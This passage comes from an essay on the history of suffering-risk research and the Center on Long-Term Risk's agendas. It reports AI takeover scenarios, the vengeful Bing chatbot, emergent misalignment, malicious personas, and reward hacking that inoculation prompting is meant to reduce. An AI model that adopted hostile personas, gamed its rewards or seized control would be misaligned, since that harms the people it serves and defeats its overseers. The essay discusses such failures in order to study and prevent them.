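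He argued that alignment researchers were best placed to do this targeted research. The first people to study s-risks had chosen the subject because the possible suffering was so vast, not because they saw a practical way to prevent it or had the right skills. Preventing an AI from developing cruel motives, or keeping its goals far from the worst outcomes, requires knowledge of how such systems work and how developers train them. He admitted that it might be too early to design such safeguards, but thought alignment researchers would be the first to notice when the time came. He suggested that they keep s-risks in mind even if they worked mostly on other things.

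The definition of an s-risk also changed, for a reason unrelated to AI. Tobias Baumann's 2017 introduction to the subject still used an older definition, suffering that vastly exceeds all suffering on Earth so far. By that definition, a galaxy-wide utopia where people sometimes had headaches could count as an s-risk. Critics took this to mean that suffering-focused researchers wanted to prevent utopia. Gloor and his colleagues therefore added the requirement that the suffering be significant compared with other expected future suffering. This made it easier for them to work with people who wanted a large and happy future.

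### Doubts about putting AI first

Magnus Vinding, who co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering with Baumann, questioned whether altruists should give AI such a high priority. In a critique published in 2018, he doubted that a single AI would suddenly take control. He expected technology to advance through many people and machines working across the economy, which would leave a small group of safety researchers with fewer decisive moments to influence. On this view, society's values and institutions matter more than the goals that one developer gives to one machine.

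The Center for Reducing Suffering has therefore worked on widening the moral circle and reducing political polarization. DiGiovanni's guide includes similar approaches, such as promoting norms against risking large-scale suffering. These approaches have the advantage of not depending on one detailed prediction of how AI will develop, but they affect so much at once that they may also cause harm nobody anticipated.

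Gloor replies that society's values have a lasting effect only if humanity stays in control. If an unaligned AI takes over, a century of growing concern for animals might make no difference unless the AI learned that concern in training. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether Vinding is right to doubt a sudden takeover. AI has advanced very quickly since 2018, which makes it riskier to rely on a slow transition. But fast progress could still come from many competing companies, so it does not rule out the widely shared power Vinding describes.

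A more radical doubt came from within the Center on Long-Term Risk. In *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), Sylvester Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and Nicolas Macé examine the idea that people should "bracket", or set aside, the consequences about which they are clueless. For example, a donor who pays for better stunning equipment in slaughterhouses can be fairly sure that it will spare some animals pain this year, but has no idea how it will affect the suffering of digital minds in a million years. If the donor brackets the effect on digital minds, the gift is a good one.

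The paper concludes that bracketing favours helping in the near term over trying to shape the distant future. A known problem with the method is that it can rank one option above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first. Kollin and colleagues reply that a natural extension to sequences of choices would stop anyone from exploiting such a circle. If they are right, a suffering-focused donor might have no reason to work out which AI future is worse. Tomasik planned something similar for his own money, though his reason was that he did not want to spend his life on speculation.

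### Language models and the agendas of 2025 and 2026

Until about 2023, most of the verdicts changed because of new arguments. Language models then gave researchers systems to study. DiGiovanni's guide cites the vengeful behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot as an example of what an AI might learn from human data. The *Measurement Research Agenda* describes the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2024 programme to measure traits that could make conflict worse, such as tendencies to make large threats, escalate disputes and recommend harsh punishments. The programme also covered helpful abilities that a model might lack, such as finding a solution that benefits both sides or designing a surrogate goal.

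Practical considerations also influenced the choice of subject. Taylor and Cook (2025) explained in *2025 Plans* that many promising ways to reduce s-risks depended on AI companies, government safety institutes and the wider safety community. The Center therefore wanted a reputation for research among these groups. It was considering personas, long interactions between several AIs, and using AI to help with strategy. It planned to choose according to how tractable each subject was, how well it suited the staff and whether outsiders would collaborate.

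The Center on Long-Term Risk chose to focus on AI personas. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) described malicious personas as an especially worrying alignment failure for s-risks. Emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow bad task becomes broadly hostile, had attracted wide interest, and the Center had contributed to the original research. Its researchers also led work on "inoculation prompting", which adds an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted trait. Fitting the training examples then requires less change to the model's general character, and the model shows less of the trait once the instruction is removed. Anthropic found that the technique helped against reward hacking and the misalignment that can follow from it.

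By 2026 the emphasis had shifted from measuring harmful traits to learning how they arise and how to steer them. In its persona agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk says that no single path to catastrophe is particularly likely, so its researchers wanted a subject that would teach them something useful in many scenarios. If an AI is misaligned, they would prefer it to be indifferent rather than malicious, and to stay on Earth rather than spread through space. These preferences compare kinds of failure, and don't commit the Center to a view on whether human direction would be better than these failures.

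Work on personas also makes cooperation easier, because people who disagree about whether alignment in general reduces suffering can agree on trying to prevent an AI from becoming sadistic. In its case for this research, the Center on Long-Term Risk argued that preventing malicious personas would probably reduce existential risk as well as s-risk.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's other main programme is on safe Pareto improvements, bargaining methods that make conflict less harmful for every party. Under DiGiovanni's April 2026 agenda, researchers will test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments that would rule out these methods later, or fail to suggest the methods when they would clearly help. They will then explain to AI companies how to keep the option open with little effort. DiGiovanni doubts that evidence from today's models will transfer well to future ones, and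 worries that training models to bargain differently could have large unintended effects. The tests therefore look for narrow, unmistakable errors. In its mid-2026 update, the Center reported some progress but said that very limited capacity was holding the programme back, and it set up a course to train more people.

The Center on Long-Term Risk is small, and staff changes have affected what it does. Clifton stepped down as director in January 2025, and Mia Taylor, who took over its research, left that August. For 2026 the Center sought $400,000, partly to hire one to three researchers on personas and one on what it calls strategic readiness. Strategic readiness research covers when it would be safe to act on the Center's ideas at all, and how its work on personas and bargaining could backfire. The Center has kept much of that research private, so outsiders cannot check how it weighs those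 dangers.

Others have turned to policy. A 2026 proposal for "suffering-focused AI governance" would bring together questions about war, concentrated power, animals and the welfare of AIs, which different fields now study separately. Its proponents want to choose among these based on how much AI will affect suffering in each area, how solvable the problems are and how neglected they are. Gloor had already judged in 2018 that AI policy was particularly promising for preventing bad futures, because careful and cooperative development would make a rushed, badly designed AI less likely. The new proposal also covers harms that could occur while humans remain fully in charge. It is mostly a list of questions, and nobody has yet shown which policies would reduce suffering the most.
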